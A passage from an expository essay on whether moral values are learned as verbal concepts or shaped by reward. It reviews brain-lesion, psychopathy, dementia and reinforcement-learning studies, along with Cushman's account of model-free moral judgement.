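But the interview does not cleanly separate knowing from caring. A woman might know that theft is unjust and still answer that the man will go to prison, because that is the only reason that matters to her. To find out whether she has the concept, researchers would need to ask her what other people would call unjust, and why. Both patients also had trouble with a puzzle unrelated to morality, and one had trouble learning to sort cards from feedback, so they may have been poor at learning from experience in general.

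#### A larger study of early damage

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, returned to the question with eight people who had suffered ventromedial damage at age 16 or earlier. The researchers compared them with nine people who had early damage elsewhere in the brain, and with the six adult patients and twelve healthy people from the 2007 study, reusing the answers those two groups had given then (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*).

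The important scenarios involved self-serving acts, such as cheating on one's taxes or pushing an annoying boss off a building. People with early ventromedial damage said yes to these more often than the other groups did. Those injured as adults nearly always said no, as healthy people do. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), the effect was larger in patients injured before age five than in those injured at school age.

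The contrast between early and adult damage suggests that signals of emotion or reward help people acquire a value in the first place. Adults who lose the region can still say what is fair, so stating a norm does not seem to require it, but children who lose it grow up with abnormal moral judgement even though people explain the rules to them. If words supplied the whole concept and feeling only came afterwards, early damage should leave the concept intact and weaken only how much the person cares about it.

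The 2014 results may show this. People with early damage gave normal answers in scenarios where, for example, a lie would save others from physical harm, so they apparently understood that other people's welfare counts. They seem to have had difficulty weighing it against their own interests.

A patient could understand as well as anyone that filing a false tax return is dishonest but, like the youngest children with their stickers, give that too little weight to change what she does. Millidge's account easily fits this case, because it holds that people learn the concept through talk and reward then sets its weight. The two patients from 1999 are harder for him to explain, but only if they really lacked the concept.

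### Other reasons why early damage might be worse

Adults who injure this region have usually had decades of practice at getting on with other people. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, a report on a patient with a malformation from birth, suggests that they may compensate by drawing on that experience. This explanation doesn't require a special role for reward, because almost any damage that makes social life harder to understand could do more harm to someone who has learned little about it yet.

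The same report raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need a working ventromedial cortex to develop normally. One patient injured on the left side at age seven had abnormal blood flow in the frontal lobes on both sides. If early damage spreads this way, patients injured early in life could have lost much more than patients injured as adults, even when their scans look alike.

Some of these patients may also miss what other people feel. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 20 patients with damage in this region were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes were not. A girl who can't see that her brother is upset when she takes his toy gets no emotional penalty, but she also lacks information about how he feels. She could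 then fail to learn a good concept of fairness through prediction because her information was poor, even if her reward system were intact.

It is also uncertain whether the ventromedial region is special. *Moral Reasoning in Children with Focal Brain Insults to Frontotemporal Regions* (Chiasson, Elkaim and colleagues, 2017) compared 15 children aged 8 to 16 with frontal or temporal lobe damage to 15 healthy children. The children said what they would do in everyday dilemmas and why, and the researchers scored the maturity of their reasons out of 50. The injured children averaged 23.5 and the healthy children 28.3. Eleven of the injured children reasoned mainly in terms of punishment or personal advantage, compared with four of the healthy ones. The injured children still chose the acceptable action in an average of 8.9 of the ten dilemmas, against 9.8 for the healthy children, so they mostly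 knew what they were supposed to do.

Six of these children had damage in the temporal lobes, and their individual scores average 24.1, slightly higher than the 23.1 average for the nine with frontal damage. These groups are too small to show that the site of the damage makes no difference. Chiasson and colleagues also cite a study of 147 children with localised brain damage in which the site did not predict social problems.

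Anderson and Tranel (2009) found more evidence that the frontal lobes play a special role. People with prefrontal damage from the first years of life developed substantial social problems, though to varying degrees, and a comparison group with childhood damage elsewhere did not show the same pattern. In the 2014 study, early damage to the region also had worse effects than early damage outside it. But that study compared eight people injured in childhood with six injured as adults, so one or two unusual patients could make a large difference. The contrast gives good reason to think that emotion and reward matter to moral learning, but it doesn't show whether they form the concept, direct a child's attention to the right events or make her care about what she has understood.

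### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy could help answer this question because people with it usually lack guilt and empathy from early in life. If people needed those feelings to learn what justice is, psychopaths should understand it poorly. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of criminals. According to Ulu, the criminals with psychopathy accepted self-serving actions more often than the others did, much as people with early ventromedial damage do.

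Cima and colleagues, among others, take a different view, according to *Rational, emotional, or both*. In their view, psychopaths may be able to tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. People high in psychopathy do tend to choose utilitarian actions without judging those actions to be right. They also find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do. They can respond to emotional information when they attend to it, but don't seem to use it in their later decisions.

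If Cima and colleagues are right, people can learn what justice is without the usual moral feelings, presumably in large part from what others say. This would be good evidence that people learn the content of values mainly through words, and would weaken the conclusion that the two patients reported in 1999 failed to learn because they lacked those feelings.

#### Moral rules and conventions

Earlier research suggested that psychopaths do have trouble with the concept of a moral rule. Most people distinguish moral rules from conventions, and think that a teacher's permission could make it fine to wear pyjamas to school but not to hit someone. Blair reported that psychopaths were worse at making this distinction, and he attributed the difficulty to a lack of empathy.

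*Psychopaths and blame* discusses a later experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, who told participants that exactly half of the rules on a list were moral. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse performance, but the hint makes the task easier. A man who recognises the five conventions on a list of ten rules, but has no idea about the rest, can use the hint to work out that the other five are moral and get all ten right. If he had to guess on those five, he would average 7.5 out of ten.

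Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in answers. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that intelligent participants can classify rules correctly by picking up patterns in how others use language, without relying on their own moral sense. However, people with more of the emotional features of psychopathy did worse, probably because they had to use their own judgement when they ran out of clues from other people's talk. If so, people can learn to classify familiar wrongs from talk, but feeling may help them recognise new ones.

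When a psychopath says that an act is wrong, he may mean only that other people think so. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers with different levels of psychopathy. The researchers asked some of them whether they personally found various actions acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both what people think society accepts and what they accept themselves. If it affected only their understanding of society's standards, it should have been related to the answers in the same way for both questions. Online workers are a milder test than prisoners, but the study makes it hard to maintain that psychopaths understand morality perfectly and don't care about it.

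Psychopaths also have reward systems that work in many respects, since they can want money or admiration as much as anyone. A psychopath who understood justice very well would therefore show only that people can learn the concept without guilt or empathy. Someone who thinks that reward shapes concepts could reply that the psychopath learned it because understanding what others call unjust helps him get what he wants.

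### Losing the concept and keeping the concern

Dementia is the most obvious place to look for the reverse case, someone who has lost the concept of a value but is still motivated by it. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes, usually in middle age or later, so patients learned their values with a healthy brain. The behavioural variant mainly changes how people act and feel.

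*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, reports that people with this variant show less empathy and more often accept harm for a better outcome. They often treat accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as permissible. These problems are especially pronounced in low-conflict scenarios, where patients with adult ventromedial injuries answer normally. Some kinds of brain damage can evidently impair even simple moral judgements after decades of experience. This weakens the argument from age a little, although dementia affects more of the brain than those injuries do.

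Researchers disagree about how behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia affects people's values. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* questions the common view that these patients are antisocial and abnormally utilitarian, because that view comes from a particular way of studying moral reasoning. In any case, the patients seem to lose concern and some understanding together, so they are not an example of the reverse case.

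Another variant starts in the temporal lobes and gradually destroys the meanings of words. Some patients reportedly lose social concepts, such as what makes a person stingy or tactless, more than other concepts. If such a patient still tried to treat people fairly, that would come close to the reverse case. But many of these patients also become less considerate, and the disease tends to spread into the frontal lobes, so a change in behaviour could come from losing the concept, the concern or both.

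Damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, has the opposite effect to ventromedial damage on judgments about moral dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage on both sides were less willing than healthy people to harm one person for the sake of several. Skin measurements also indicated stronger emotional arousal in the patients. However, there is no sign that they had lost the concept of harm or of justice, so the study doesn't show that people can still care about a value after losing the concept of it.

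Nobody seems to have clearly shown that a person can lose the concept of a value and keep the motivation. This may be partly because caring about fairness requires some way of recognising it. In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), if f no longer distinguishes fair situations from unfair ones, even a large weight on fairness has no effect on V. The absence of such cases is therefore weaker evidence against separate systems than it would be for two abilities that don't depend on each other, such as speaking and recognising faces.

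A person could still lose one form of the concept and keep another. A woman with dementia might be unable to explain the word "unfair" or sort written examples, but get upset when a carer gives another resident a much smaller slice of cake. As with aphasia, researchers would have to test her without words. They would also have to check that she objected even when her own slice was the largest, and that she wasn't just reacting to unevenly arranged plates. If she passed, her concern for fairness would not depend on the verbal form of the concept, but she would still have some concept of fairness, because she could tell when the slices were unfair.

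## Whether reward changes a concept or only attaches to it

Brain injuries show what a person can lose but rarely whether reward helped form a concept, which learning experiments can test more directly. Researchers can measure how similar two things seem to someone, reward her for choosing one of them, and then measure the similarity again when no reward is at stake. In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), if reward only sets w, she should want the rewarded thing more, but the two should seem as similar as before. If reward also shapes f, their perceived similarity should change.

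One difficulty is that people may count their own liking as part of how alike two things are. A simple way to write this is:

judged difference = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + k × |V(x) − V(y)|

The first part is the distance between the two representations, and k is how much liking affects the judgment. Suppose a red shape and a green shape are 2 apart in f, and neither is worth anything. If the red one then becomes worth 1 and k is 0.5, the judged difference rises to 2.5, although f has stayed the same. A test with right and wrong answers is therefore more convincing evidence that f has changed than a test that asks for an impression.

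### A network that learned from points

Sotala's evidence that reward can shape f comes from a program that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. It learned to play 49 Atari video games about as well as a professional games tester. In its internal map of Space Invaders, screens with similar expected rewards lay close together, including some that looked quite different. Screens that looked alike but had different expected rewards lay further apart.

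The grouping tells us more than the separation does. The last step in a network of this kind is a weighted sum like the one in the formula, so it can't give two screens different values unless it represents them differently:

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

If the weight vector has length 2 and two screens' values differ by 1, their representations must be at least 0.5 apart. But screens of equal value can have representations that are far apart. When the network gave very different-looking screens nearby representations, it had formed something like a category.

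So a learner can form categories from reward alone, without any words. This doesn't show that people do, because the network had nothing else to learn from, while children also learn by predicting what they will see and hear. The network's map also covered only Space Invaders, but a concept of justice has to work in both a playground and a courtroom.

### Reward and the choice of features

Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, looked for a similar process in people. Their 33 volunteers had to learn which of two fruits different Pac-Man-like characters preferred. The characters differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe angle, but only two of these features mattered in each round. For example, green characters with vertical stripes might always prefer the same fruit, whichever way they faced. Volunteers saw whether each choice was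 right, and those who learned faster earned more money.

A volunteer could memorise all eight combinations of features, or ignore the irrelevant feature and learn only four. Learning four is quicker because each case comes up twice as often. With a learning rate of 0.3, sixteen trials would take someone tracking eight cases about 51 per cent of the way to the correct values, and someone tracking four about 76 per cent. Both would eventually reach the same V, so only the course of learning shows which f a person is using.

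The four-case strategy better explained people's choices in 212 of 449 rounds, and it became more common as the session went on. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the expected reward and also differed between the two strategies. When the expected reward was high, this region's activity was more closely linked to activity in the visual cortex. People with a stronger link learned the rules faster, but the relation between this link and the four-case strategy was not statistically reliable.

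These are only correlations, so the researchers tried to add value to a feature artificially. They scanned 22 of the volunteers again and paid them for making a disc on a screen grow. The volunteers didn't know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature, such as a colour. After two sessions, the volunteers each played sixteen more rounds of the fruit game. They used the four-case strategy in 70 per cent of the rounds in which the rewarded feature mattered (123 of 176) and 51 per cent of those in which it didn't (90 of 176). Practice can't explain the difference, since the same people played both kinds of round.

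This is good evidence that reward can affect which features people use to form categories. However, the volunteers could already see colours and stripes, and the researchers had told them that one feature would be irrelevant. They got the idea of ignoring a feature from the instructions, and reward influenced which one they ignored. The researchers also inferred the strategies from people's choices and did not ask whether the characters had come to look more alike. The equivalent for fairness might be a child who can already see who did the work and who got the cake, and who has learned from past rewards to notice one before the other.

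### Whether things come to seem more alike

In *Reward morphs non-spatial cognitive maps in humans*, Moneta, Doeller and colleagues (2025) measured how people judged similarity before and after learning about rewards. More than 70 people looked at pictures of trees that varied in their number of leaves and fruits, and judged which of two trees was more like a third. Each question had a correct answer. Over the next two sessions, they learned by trial and error which trees earned rewards. For one group, these were trees with few leaves and many fruits. For the other, they were trees with many leaves and few fruits. Everyone then repeated the similarity test, which offered no rewards.

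Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points in one group and 3.5 in the other, but only for the kind of tree that had earned that group rewards. The groups saw the same trees but improved on opposite kinds, which is hard to explain without a change in f. When judging trees that had never earned anything, people also tended to choose whichever option lay in the direction of the rewarded kind. Moneta and colleagues compare this to gravity and think that reward pulls the surrounding parts of a mental map towards it. A simpler explanation is that people had got used to picking trees of the rewarded kind, but that would explain only this bias, not the better accuracy. In preliminary brain scan results, changes in the hippocampus fitted the idea of a pull, but findings from the visual cortex and part of the frontal lobes were mixed.

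People here got better at telling the rewarded trees apart, whereas Sotala would expect situations with similar rewards to become more alike. They may have improved because they had to find the best tree in that group, so small differences mattered. When a task requires people to sort things into categories, they come to see members of the same category as more alike. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), people sorted pictures into two categories over 200 trials, with feedback on their mistakes. Those who learned the categories then rated pictures from the same category as more similar than before, and pictures from different categories as less similar. Those who had the same training but failed to learn the categories didn't come to see pictures from the same category as more alike.

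Together these results suggest that feedback enlarges the differences that matter for a task and shrinks those that don't. Wu (2025) similarly proposes that mental maps stretch along whichever feature changes the reward fastest.

But it's unclear how much of this is due to reward. Being told "wrong" may be unpleasant, but it is also information that a learner who only wanted to predict the right category could use in the same way. The same goes for the trees, because someone trying to predict which ones bring a reward has to look closely at those that might.

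Brain scans are ambiguous in a similar way. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* compared food pictures that predicted real food with food pictures that didn't, and with erotic and gruesome images. Across ten brain regions, responses to the pictures that predicted food differed from responses to all the others, including the other food pictures. But the comparison used each region's average activity, so the difference might reflect how much people wanted the food (V) rather than how they represented the pictures (f). *Neural Representations of Reward-Related Memories Shift across Development* looked at finer patterns of activity in people aged 8 to 25. While people were memorising items, the patterns for high-reward items resembled one another more than those for low-reward items did, but this difference was absent when people later recalled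 them. Reward may have changed how closely people paid attention without causing a lasting change in how they represented the items.

#### Generous people and profitable people

The experiment closest to morality is about generosity. Familiar and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *Social Value Learning Shifts Conceptual Representations of Faces*, showed 20 people the faces of nine supposed players who had divided points with them. On each trial, participants picked one of two players and saw how many points that player had given them, and out of how many. Their point totals determined a cash bonus. One player gave an average of 75 points out of 375, and another gave 15 out of 19. The first gave five times as many points, but the second was far more generous.

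Before and after four days of this, the participants arranged the faces on a screen, with similar people close together. At first the arrangement reflected how the faces looked (a correlation of 0.59 with other people's judgments of physical likeness). Afterwards this correlation was 0.03, and the distances between faces reflected differences in generosity (0.65), with no reliable relation to points (0.17).

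This is hard to explain with a simple reward account, which predicts that the points that earned the money would determine who seemed alike. Byrnes could reply that generous treatment is itself rewarding because it feels like approval. A predictive learner would also group the players by generosity, because generosity predicts how someone will behave elsewhere better than wealth does. When asked whom they would like to work with on a task that didn't involve money, the participants gave some weight to points but more to generosity.

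Asking participants to arrange faces by how similar the people are may encourage them to think about character, and Familiar and Thompson-Schill accept that the setting could have influenced the results. As far as anyone can tell, the participants' concept of generosity didn't change. They already had the concept, and learned how generous nine strangers were.

### How instructions change learning from reward

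Words can also change what people learn from reward. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, had people choose between options that paid off with different probabilities. They falsely told participants that one option was the best or the worst. Participants kept following this advice even though their own experience contradicted it.

This might happen in the brain in two ways. The striatum, which learns from reward, might learn the true odds but be overruled when the person chooses. Or the regions that hold the instruction might distort what the striatum learns. The model that best fitted people's choices supports the second explanation. It gives more weight than usual to outcomes that agree with the instruction and less to outcomes that contradict it.

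Imagine that someone has heard that a symbol is the best one, but it really pays 1 on only 40 per cent of trials and nothing on the rest. Without the instruction, its learned value V would settle around 0.4. If the instruction doubles the learning rate after a win and halves it after a loss, V settles where the two pulls balance:

0.4 × 2 × (1 − V) = 0.6 × ½ × V

This gives V ≈ 0.73. She has heard nothing about a second symbol, which is rewarded on 60 per cent of trials, and its value settles at 0.6. She therefore keeps choosing the worse symbol, and her own experience seems to confirm her choice.

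Researchers don't all agree on this mechanism. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* also concludes that instructions affect how people process outcomes, not their initial preferences or the moment of choice. But *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis* describes conflicting proposals that the prefrontal cortex biases, weakens or overrides the learning signals.

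If the same thing happens with values, it would help explain why a concern for fairness outlasts praise. A girl who has heard all her life that sharing is good might give disappointing outcomes half the usual weight. In the earlier example, ten unpraised rounds would then lower the learned value of sharing from 0.65 to about 0.39 instead of 0.23. The value would still fall, so she would need another reason to keep sharing.

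People can also learn what an option is worth from true instructions, not only by trial and error. In the experiment Li, Delgado and Phelps (2010) report in *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning*, people who knew the real odds chose better, and their brains' reward regions responded less to each outcome, as would be expected if they had less to learn from a win or a loss.

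Some learning seems not to respond to instructions. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, the researchers taught people to fear certain cues and then switched which cues were dangerous. They told one group about the switch and let the other find out from experience. The striatum and part of the frontal lobes adjusted when people were told, but the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learned only from experience in both groups. Similarly, a man who has just heard that his new boss is fair might believe it and still tense up when she calls him in.

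#### Turning a picture into a goal

Words can determine what counts as a reward. In the experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people learned to make choices that led to an abstract image only because the task made that image their goal. When the goal changed on every trial, they learned more slowly than when they were earning points. In an experiment with 93 participants where the goal stayed the same throughout, people learned as quickly from the image as from points. By the end, they also liked the goal image more than the other images, though they had liked them all almost equally at the start.

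This is a small laboratory example of turning a means into an end, as Rigoli describes it. It also gives some support to Millidge's idea of pseudo-primary rewards, since the image had no value until the task gave it one. But the participants were mostly cooperative young adults in a single session, and nobody tested whether they still cared about the image a week later. Treating a meaningless image as valuable also took effort, which may have left less effort for learning. If so, children might find it easier to adopt an ideal that stays the same than one that adults redefine every time they mention it.

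### What emotional words do in the brain

Talk can give real motivating force to an ideal only if words affect the chemical systems that carry reward signals. Batten, Hartle and colleagues (2025) measured three of these chemicals, dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, while people judged positive, negative and neutral words, in *Emotional words evoke region- and valence-specific patterns of concurrent neuromodulator release*. The measurements track changes within a fraction of a second but require a probe inside the brain, so the samples were small. Measurements came from thirteen people in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and from six in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobes.

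Emotional words changed the release of these chemicals in both regions, but no single chemical corresponded to positive or to negative words. The pattern depended on the region and on whether the word was positive or negative. For dopamine in the cingulate, it also depended on the side of the brain.

A word on a screen can therefore affect systems that also handle food and pain. Millidge's account and Byrnes's account of thoughts that trigger rewards both depend on this. The result doesn't show whether the words got their emotional charge from experience or through valence spreading. Nor does it show that the release teaches the brain anything, since a word could set off a brief response without making anyone more likely to act on it.

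### When the concepts come first

People can learn how things are arranged before they learn what they are worth, as the verbal account requires. Garvert (2023) taught people where items belonged in an imaginary space, and only later had them choose between items whose rewards depended on where they were in that space. The participants could then use their knowledge of the space to guess the reward for an item they had not tried.

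Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested a similar idea with artificial learners in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024). They asked people to rate short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. They also asked people and language models to judge how similar the actions were. Each learner then repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on the human rating. The researchers fixed each learner's representation in advance, so the learner could learn only w in the formula. Learners whose similarity judgments were more like people's learned the values faster, chose fewer bad actions while learning and did better with actions they had never tried.

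An example with a single lesson shows why. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the learner predicts a new action's score by multiplying the known action's score by the similarity between the two. If stealing sweets scores −10, a learner that rates stealing a bicycle as 0.8 similar will expect −8 for it. Another learner, which groups actions by whether they involve food, rates the similarity at 0.1, so it expects −1 and may well try stealing the bicycle. Wynn and colleagues also show that mistakes about how similar new actions are to old ones do more harm than equal mistakes about how similar the old ones are to each other.

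This supports Millidge's claim that reward can quickly attach value to existing concepts, at least if they are the right ones. It doesn't show where people get those concepts. The human similarity judgments may also already include some of the values the learner is supposed to learn, since people may rate stealing and lying as similar partly because both are bad. In the researchers' first simulations, the best representation did include those values, because the researchers built its similarities directly from the moral scores.

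### From shapes and gambles to justice

None of these experiments, including the one on generosity, tested whether reward changes a moral concept. The results extend to justice only if reward affects an ideal over a childhood in the same way that it affects a mental map of trees over two days.

There are reasons to doubt this. In the laboratory, people get feedback within seconds, hundreds of times, on features they can see. Rewards for acting justly often come late or never, and people may disagree about whether the act was just. Participants also know little about the cartoon characters when they start, so a few rewards can make a large difference. By the time a girl is old enough to think about bribed judges, she has heard and seen a great deal about fairness, so a single reward should have less effect on how she groups the cases.

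On the other hand, a childhood is much longer than an experiment, and small effects could add up. If two sessions can make people nearly four percentage points better at telling rewarded trees apart, years of quarrels with a brother could plausibly make a child better at telling a fair bargain from an unfair one. She might have learned the word "fair" from her parents but learned to make many of its finer distinctions from bargains that left her worse off.

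Researchers could use short stories to test whether reward changes a concept. Adults would first judge which of two stories is more like a third. The stories might describe a bribed referee, a queue-jumper and a teacher who marks her favourites generously. One group would then earn money over several sessions by sorting the stories according to an unfamiliar principle of fairness. A second group would learn the same principle from examples, without payment or scores. A month later, both groups would repeat the similarity test with some new stories. If only the paid group's judgements had changed, reward would have altered how they represent fairness. If both groups' judgements had changed equally, the examples would have been enough to change the concept without payment.

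## Whether values change by instruction or by consequences

If abstract values are mainly verbal concepts, a good explanation should be able to change them. If reward shapes them, the results of people's own actions should change them more than explanations do.

### Two ways of valuing an act

The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) argues that people value acts in two ways. They can predict what an act will lead to and judge how good that would be, which is called model-based learning because it requires a model of what causes what. They can also store a value for the act itself, based on how it turned out before. This is model-free learning, and people who use it may not know why an act feels good or bad.

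A standard experiment with rats shows the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then feed it until it loses interest in food and put it back in the cage with the lever. Under some conditions the rat stops pressing, but under others it carries on.

A rat that plans ahead would stop, because it values pressing by what pressing leads to:

V(press) = P(food | press) × current value of food

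If pressing always brings food, and food is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0 to a full one, V drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the rat is full. A stored value stays the same during the meal and starts to fall only when the rat presses again and gets food it doesn't want.

Cushman uses this distinction to explain a puzzle about moral dilemmas. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people approve of flipping a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Few approve of pushing a man in front of it, although this also sacrifices one person to save five. Thinking about the outcome favours saving the five in both cases. But when people have pushed someone, or seen it done on a playground or in a film, it has usually ended badly, so pushing has a negative stored value that flipping a switch lacks.

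Cushman objects to describing such conflicts as reason against emotion, as psychologists often do, because a person who calculated only that five is more than one would have no motive to save anybody. Both ways of judging need to represent some things as better than others. On his theory, one assigns that value to outcomes and the other to acts.

### Pretending to hurt someone

In an experiment published in 2012, Cushman and his colleagues had people act out violence that the participants knew was harmless. For example, they hit a plastic pipe that stood in for a man's leg under his trousers with a hammer, and hit a baby doll against a table. Blood vessels near the skin's surface narrowed, which is a sign of aversion. The reaction was stronger than when participants watched somebody else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't look harmful.

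Watching produced no stronger a reaction than the harmless movements did. If people were reacting to the thought of a shattered leg, those who watched should have reacted too, so Cushman concludes that people are averse to the act itself. This is a reasonable reading, but someone who swings the hammer may picture the injury more vividly than someone who watches. She may also dislike how she thinks she looks to the experimenter, as Byrnes's idea of Approval Reward would suggest.

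Cushman also reports that such aversions predict moral judgements. People rated how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife and to see a footballer break his leg. The more they disliked the idea of the stabbing, the more they condemned sacrificing one person to save several, even when two years passed between the two tasks. Their dislike of seeing the injury predicted little. Ayars (2016) replies in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments* that the link is only a correlation. People who take the rule against killing especially seriously might both condemn such sacrifices and dislike miming a murder.

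### Acts that people have never tried

Firing a heavy replica gun in the experimenter's face seemed to be one of the acts participants found most unpleasant. Most participants were Harvard students who had presumably never shot anyone, and very few people have been punished for killing. A theory that traces aversion to past punishment has to explain why people are averse to acts they have never tried.

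Cushman answers that people also learn by watching and listening. A boy can see a shooting in a film, or hear from his mother what a bullet does. In fear experiments, people who have learned only from others that a signal goes with a painful shock react to the signal with sweating and amygdala activity.

Ayars agrees that the theory needs something like this, since we have never done most of the things we condemn, but she calls the evidence tentative. Fear of a signal also differs from a stored value for an action. Some studies of people watching others win or lose find prediction errors in the part of the striatum that links actions to rewards, but other studies don't. When these prediction errors appear, they seem weaker than those for a person's own wins and losses.

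A better reply within Cushman's theory is that a stored value can belong to an act described in general terms, such as "harm a person". Ayars points out that Cushman needs this assumption anyway to explain why people condemn poisoning someone's drink, because putting things into drinks has no history of bad outcomes.

The formula V(x) = w · f(x) shows how this could work. Suppose that f has two features, whether an act harms someone and whether it involves serving a drink. A girl's scoldings for hitting have set the first weight at −1, and pleasant tea parties have set the second at 0.2. Serving a poisoned drink has both features:

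V = (−1 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) = −0.8

She is strongly averse to poisoning people, though she has never done it or seen it done.

This reply saves the theory but limits what reward can explain. Being scolded for hitting affects the girl's view of poisoning only if she already represents both as ways of harming a person. Reward set how much that feature counts for her, but the feature itself could have come from prediction, talk or an innate moral grammar. And if hearing about bullets is enough to make her averse to shooting, words can train stored values too.

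### Aversion without condemnation

Ayars also objects that finding an act unpleasant is different from thinking it wrong. In her example, a man whose favourite café is held up by an armed robber may never want to go to a café again, but he won't think badly of people who do. Similarly, the participants who hated hitting the doll surely didn't think they were doing wrong. Ayars suggests that to condemn an act, people must also recognise that it breaks a rule, and that aversion may make breaking the rule seem serious. If so, stored values partly explain why breaking moral rules seems serious, but people learn the rules themselves in another way, perhaps by inferring them from examples as Nichols describes.

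She also doubts that people's judgements reflect their histories of reward. About 90 per cent of people think it wrong to push the man, and children as young as three agree. If reward histories shaped this judgement, men should condemn the push more than women do, because boys use physical force more than girls and so should have had more bad experiences with it. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices.

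A few early experiences may be enough to form a value. With a learning rate of 0.1, a child scolded 30 times for pushing has learned about 96 per cent of the full negative value, and a child scolded 60 times has learned 99.8 per cent, so the two would feel almost the same about pushing. This makes the theory hard to test, since nearly every child gets scolded for pushing.

The theory is less able to explain why intentions matter. People think it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Cushman explains that pushing the man requires the subgoal of harming a person, which has usually led to tears and reprimands, whereas diverting a train has not. But everyone who hears the story knows that diverting the train also kills someone. Ayars argues that the explanation works only if people have fared worse after intending harm than after merely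 foreseeing it. That seems unlikely, because a child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that the others will fall and break, also gets into trouble. Mikhail's innate principles could account for the distinction more directly.

### Changing a stored value

Joshua Greene largely accepts Cushman's account of where stored values come from, but he objects to relying on them. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he says he used to suggest that people have an innate horror of violence at close quarters, but has become increasingly convinced that learning plays the main part. He argues that learned intuitions are reliable only if people have learned from representative cases, with feedback that reflects what they really value. Intuitions about the trolley problem fail the first condition, since pushing people almost never saves lives. Intuitions about disputes between groups often fail the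 second, because each group rewards its members for sharing its views.

Greene also points out that an intuition can draw on a lifetime of experience and still be inflexible when someone uses it. A person can decide to ignore her horror at pushing the man, but she can't make it disappear. He imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison. Someone could warn the rat if it could plan and understood English, but if it had only stored values, the only way to change its behaviour would be to make the food cause nausea.

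If this applies to people, an explanation should change their conclusions sooner than their feelings. For example, a man might believe that his new boss is fair but still tense up when she calls him in.

### Learning from how moral choices turn out

People may also learn from consequences how to make moral decisions in general. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) gave people realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma. Across four experiments with 2,328 participants in total, Maier and colleagues report that people's decisions changed over just 13 choices. Participants came to rely more on whichever strategy had produced results they considered morally better,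 according to UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lieder, *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026).

The change carried over to new cases. Maier, Cheung and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier version of the work, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, that it also affected participants' answers on a questionnaire about utilitarian views. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues note in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* that it affected a decision about donating real money in a separate experiment. These results suggest that people had learned something more general than which answer to give in a particular story, though not that the change would last for years.

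#### The runaway wagon

Tahmasebi and colleagues then asked whether people learn such strategies by planning or by storing values. Their 130 participants each made 125 decisions about where to send a runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous germs. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2 per cent of its victims, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Moral rules favoured the reservoir because the boss had ordered staff to obey track closures, while weighing up the deaths favoured the closed track. In 30 per cent of cases, a computer error sent the wagon the wrong way.

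These errors make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of learning. Imagine that a woman chooses the reservoir, the computer sends the wagon down the closed track by mistake, and the colleague escapes. If she has only stored values, she will credit her decision to choose the reservoir and be more likely to repeat it. If she plans, she will conclude that the closed track is safer than she thought. Suppose that she values the closed track at 0.4 and the reservoir at −0.2, where 1 means that things always go well and −1 that they always go badly. Before the escape, her two options are worth:

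V(choose closed track) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.22

V(choose reservoir) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.02

If the escape raises the value of the closed track to 0.7, switching to that track is worth 0.43 and the other option is worth 0.07. Its lead grows from 0.24 to 0.36, so she is more likely to switch.

When the wagon went where participants had sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. After a computer error, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning cancelled each other out. The researchers estimate that planning had an average weight of 45 per cent in people's choices and stored values 55 per cent.

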